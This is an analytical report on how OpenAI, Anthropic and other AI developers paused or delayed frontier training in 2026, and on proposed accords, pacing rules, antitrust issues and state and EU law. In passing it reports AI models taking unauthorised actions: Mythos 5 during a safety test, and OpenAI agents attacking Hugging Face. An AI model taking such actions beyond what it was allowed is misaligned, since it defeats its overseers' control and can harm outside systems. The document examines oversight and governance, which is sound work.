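In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced a slowdown four days later, which Axios called a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

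About two weeks after that, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two security incidents reported in late July, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses as similar.

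Given these dates, the training pause probably overlapped with Anthropic's statement that no pause was required. The two are compatible if Anthropic meant only that its policy did not oblige it to stop, which was true after version 3.0. But outsiders who read the August statement would have had little reason to suspect a pause. A public promise to pause would have required Anthropic to explain itself at the time.

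Anthropic also made a longer-lasting sacrifice. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and it later blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Moving engineers off products attracts less attention than a pause, but it uses a resource that companies compete for intensely.

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a longer delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. Twenty days earlier, the company had said that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

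Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required this delay. Version 3.4 required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or if every close competitor could make a strong case that it had contained the risk. OpenAI was close behind or level, and its disclosures that autumn gave little support for such a case. Anthropic therefore did more than its written promise required. Nine months earlier, it had removed a promise that might have required much more.

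Six weeks is short compared with the years of delay Karnofsky had feared. But if AI progress was becoming twice as fast, as Anthropic's threshold describes, six weeks would equal twelve weeks of progress at the earlier pace. A company racing to list its shares would not normally accept that delay without a good reason.

The delay has other possible explanations. Amodei was asking Congress for laws on the pace of AI development, and slowing down his own company first would strengthen his case. Anthropic may also have needed the time for security work that its summer incidents had shown to be urgent. Outsiders never saw the original start date, so they cannot check that the run would otherwise have begun six weeks earlier.

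Amodei has written that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice. The Pentagon dispute supports Amodei's claim well, but the training delays are weaker evidence because only Anthropic knows what it gave up by delaying.

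### Shorter tests and late reports

Companies have kept smaller promises less reliably, even though keeping them would usually delay a launch by only days or weeks. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation in August.

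A late report still counts as a report, so a scorecard may not show the problem. A report is meant to tell people about a model's dangers before they rely on it, so it partly fails if millions of people are already using the model. Calling a release an "experiment" or a "preview" can have the same effect, because the company can argue that it doesn't have to report yet. Bromley and Powell described this kind of gap between means and ends.

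Testing periods also became shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. When OpenAI published its revised framework the same month, Fortune quoted a critic who accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the document at all. Automation may explain some of the change, but it cannot fully replace slow laboratory studies or outside experts, who need time to learn how a model behaves.

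OpenAI did better with Astra, publishing the system card on the day of release. Media attention and the Critical label would have made a missing system card very conspicuous. Companies seem more likely to publish on time when many people are waiting for the document.

Companies also delay launches for reasons unrelated to safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The Financial Times reported that August that DeepSeek had delayed a model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Delays of weeks or months are thus normal. A company can describe a delay caused by technical problems as caution, and outsiders usually cannot tell the difference.

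### Promises or accidents?

| Episode | Did a written promise require it? | Immediate trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits for the Pentagon | Yes | A customer's demand | No set end |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | No specific threshold applied | Hacking ability | About two months until a safer version went on general sale |
| OpenAI slows Astra | Yes, but OpenAI wrote the standard during the episode | A test result, soon after an accident | 27 days from warning to release |
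| OpenAI's September halt | A review, and arguably a halt | A failed control and public disclosures | 11 days, probably about six for most work |
| Anthropic's summer pause | No | Accidents | Several weeks |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Apparently not | No single public event | At least six weeks |

The two-week pause at OpenAI, the September halt and Anthropic's summer pause all came after something had gone wrong. If commitments alone had driven these pauses, they should have begun when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but did not stop training then. Roon, a commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer pauses and said that next time companies should act before they lose control of anything.

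Companies sometimes acted without an accident to prompt them. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, and OpenAI applied extra controls to Astra after a test. In both cases, the company measured a danger and acted on the result, which is what safety frameworks are for. The Astra case also suggests that a threshold can be useful even when the promise attached to it is weak. The threshold gave staff an agreed point at which to raise the alarm and outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI's response.

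The clearest example of a binding promise comes from the Pentagon dispute, which was about Anthropic's limits on use rather than a pause. Those limits were simple enough that both sides knew what would break them, and Anthropic could keep them without slowing its research. The pause commitments were much vaguer. OpenAI had to decide what a Critical standard was, when Astra had reached the threshold and how much safety was enough, all while its rivals were catching up.

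The summer pauses may also have done the two leading companies less competitive harm because both slowed down at about the same time. Restraint ought to work this way in an assurance game. But neither company could have relied on the other slowing down, since Anthropic did not disclose its pause until the start of September. A secret pause makes the company's own systems safer but gives a rival no reason to pause too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

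Every pause was short, and each ended when the company itself decided that its safeguards were good enough. Neither company is known to have lost its place among the leaders because of a pause. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company. Spending six months making a model safe while a competitor sold an equivalent would be a much harder test, which neither company has yet faced in public.

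## Attempts to replace separate promises with shared rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to start and end their pauses in 2026. During the same months, executives and staff at the leading companies began asking for common rules, as Emery and Trist would have expected of organizations that cannot cope with a turbulent field on their own. By 5 December they had signed two joint declarations and published several detailed plans, but none of these could force a company to slow down, and the only binding rules came from legislators.

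### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control its results. Because competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so the statement had support from some senior leaders as well as staff.

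John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game, where companies may abandon restraint only because each misjudges what the others want. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

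Also in July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body with the same powers would combine a serious penalty with government backing, as the nuclear industry's arrangement does.

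*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. It is expected to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). If the body only tested models, it would be much weaker than FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need agreed measurements, a clear division of responsibilities and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

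The proposals attracted far more attention on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

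Seventeen days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text sets out four levels of checks on each company, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), and Basu summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

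Another joint text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It is less demanding on both points than the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies accepted a deadline and promised not to develop a model at all in extreme cases.

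### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

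He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
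2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By 30 November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. This part of the plan has progressed furthest, and it required no agreement between competitors.

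Access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers go faster. Its concern is reasonable, but rivals who are deciding whether to slow down have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. In the nuclear industry, utilities' chief executives hear one another's INPO grades, although the grades are kept secret from the public.

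METR's conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that, less than two months after Amodei's essay, the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

In his second essay, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that states should in most areas be free to go further than a federal law, and that companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

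The speed limit is a waiting period of at least 60 days before a company can use a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version right away, as an experiment, for each of its models that advances the frontier. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought even a 14-day wait would help prevent a loop in which each model immediately starts building the next without review.

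Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and six 60-day waits to almost a year. The real delay would be shorter either way, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The wait would still give them some time to study each new model before it influenced its successor, a more modest goal than slowing AI overall.

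### Limits on speed or limits on ability

On the day Amodei's second essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

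OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. They then calculate

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

where p₁ to p_N are those probabilities and N is the number of pieces. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a value below which companies could not go until they had reached a certain safety milestone. They would have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of the training data, or their results would not be comparable.

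Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A commentator from METR thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, so a company could stay within a fixed limit on computing power and still make rapid progress.

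Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss measures only the result of pretraining. A limit on loss would therefore leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and could miss much of what makes models capable. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning.

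Anthropic had proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These cover more of what happens inside a company but would be harder to turn into a single limit.

The companies also disagree about what should end a slowdown. A waiting period ends on a fixed date, which an evaluator can easily check if they know when training finished, but the company may proceed on the fifteenth day even if its safeguards are poor. Under a capability limit, the company has to wait until its safeguards are good enough, so somebody has to decide what is good enough. When OpenAI made that decision for Astra, it wrote the standard and judged the result itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,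 2026) points out that OpenAI's new proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

Still, OpenAI published sensitive figures, and Anthropic published similar figures within about two weeks. Each company gave up little compared with a pause, but rivals in a repeated game can build trust through small exchanges.

### Antitrust law

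An American developer can delay a model for as long as it likes, but developers that agree to delay together risk the kind of antitrust lawsuit that banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance feared.

Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Mills, it would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. One such threat is distillation, in which a developer copies some of the abilities of a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. The sponsors say the bill would keep the ban on price-fixing.

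This would protect exchanges that most developers already want, since distillation costs the leaders money. An exemption for sharing information probably would not cover an agreement to delay products. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before it works on safety. He is right about evaluators and published measurements, but an agreed slowdown would carry much more legal risk. Pachocki's version of capability limits may avoid some of this risk because each company would adopt the limits individually. However, competition authorities can object to parallel announcements too.

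### Companies outside the agreement, and China

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord and the Paris Call, and both joined the talks on a standards body. Google signed the accord and joined the talks but did not sign the Paris Call. Meta signed only the accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. No Chinese developer signed the accord, so a company that wants to invoke a competitor clause can cite several rivals that did not sign.

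Competition from China limits how much even a perfect agreement among American companies could slow AI development. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. If that lead were six months, the companies could spend up to six months more on safety in total before a Chinese developer overtook them. He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips, which help preserve the lead.

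Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is training.

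Musk suggested that leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models. Mills reports that the consultancy Concordia AI found five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with at least one release in the year to June 2026. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of this sets a common limit, but the hotline could help each government learn about the other's failures sooner.

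### David Sacks's challenge

On 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

Sacks's challenge has some force, because any company can slow its own work, and doing so at a real sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a company may sincerely want a common slowdown and still refuse to go first, because it would lose ground to rivals that continue. According to Berkowitz, Sacks himself spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he is right, a company would have a good reason to decline his challenge.

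The companies partly accepted it. OpenAI halted most work on its most capable models for several days in September, and Anthropic later adopted its waiting period and delayed its next pretraining run. Both companies remained free to end these steps, but they did more than they would have needed to if they were only seeking favourable rules. Sacks had asked the companies to pace frontier development, but he was apparently satisfied with much less. When the six companies signed the White House accord, which contained audits and controls but no slowdown, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

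### Whether shared rules protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued that the leaders' safety proposals looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant companies write the rules for everyone. Other critics argued that a company with secure supplies of chips can survive a slower pace more easily than a challenger that depends on moving quickly. Cohere competes with the leading companies, so it has commercial reasons to object, though its argument could still be right.

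Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the same companies but draws a different conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and sees regulation as a way to change them. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of a company that was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. An agreement that keeps every company in its current position may benefit the leader most.

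The reply is that many of the proposed rules would mainly restrict the leaders. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so developers that are catching up could ignore it. New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also opposes using regulation to shield companies from lawsuits, although such a shield would be very valuable to Anthropic.

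The charge is more convincing against the private standards body that three companies are now discussing, if those companies run it. The companies could, for example, require developers to monitor how customers use their models, which an open-weight developer cannot do once people have downloaded them. Hollywood's largest studios had this kind of power over independent producers through the Production Code's seal.

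An AI standards body strong enough to discipline OpenAI could also keep Cohere out of the market. People who do not work for the leading developers should therefore set the rules and hear appeals. In finance, the SEC supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. OpenAI has accepted some legal requirements by backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require embedded evaluators.

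### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the promises in a large developer's published framework legally binding until the developer removes them. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the financial news site The Paypers.

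The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes and explains the changes. If it removes a pause commitment, it no longer has a duty to pause. Making promises enforceable can therefore encourage companies to promise less, and Anthropic's separate document for California contains less than the company's own policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but they will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would lose much less money from that fine than from a long delay, so the law relies heavily on publicity.

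The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds a requirement for annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could see some of the evidence that was unavailable to Wang and colleagues, who scored companies only on public documents. But none of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

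European rules come closer to replacing separate promises with shared rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company defines "acceptable" and makes the first judgment, as it does under its own framework, but a regulator can challenge that judgment. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

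The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and within a month it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills. It has had little time to show how strictly it will judge the way companies assess their own risks.

As of 5 December 2026, the arrangements stood as follows:

| Arrangement | Status | Would it make a company pause? |
|---|---|---|
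| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the company's own framework does |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Possibly, if the risks are unacceptable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | It sets no common stopping point |
| Illinois law | Law, takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | It sets no common stopping point |
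| White House accord | Signed, not legally binding | No |
| Paris Call | Signed, without deadlines or risk limits | No |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | No, but they could check a pause |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion | Undecided |
| Waiting period for self-improvement | 14 days at Anthropic, at least 60 proposed for law | It delays one use of a new model |
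| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed | Yes, but nobody has set the first limit |
| Antitrust exemption | Proposed in a Senate bill | No, and it may not cover an agreed pause |
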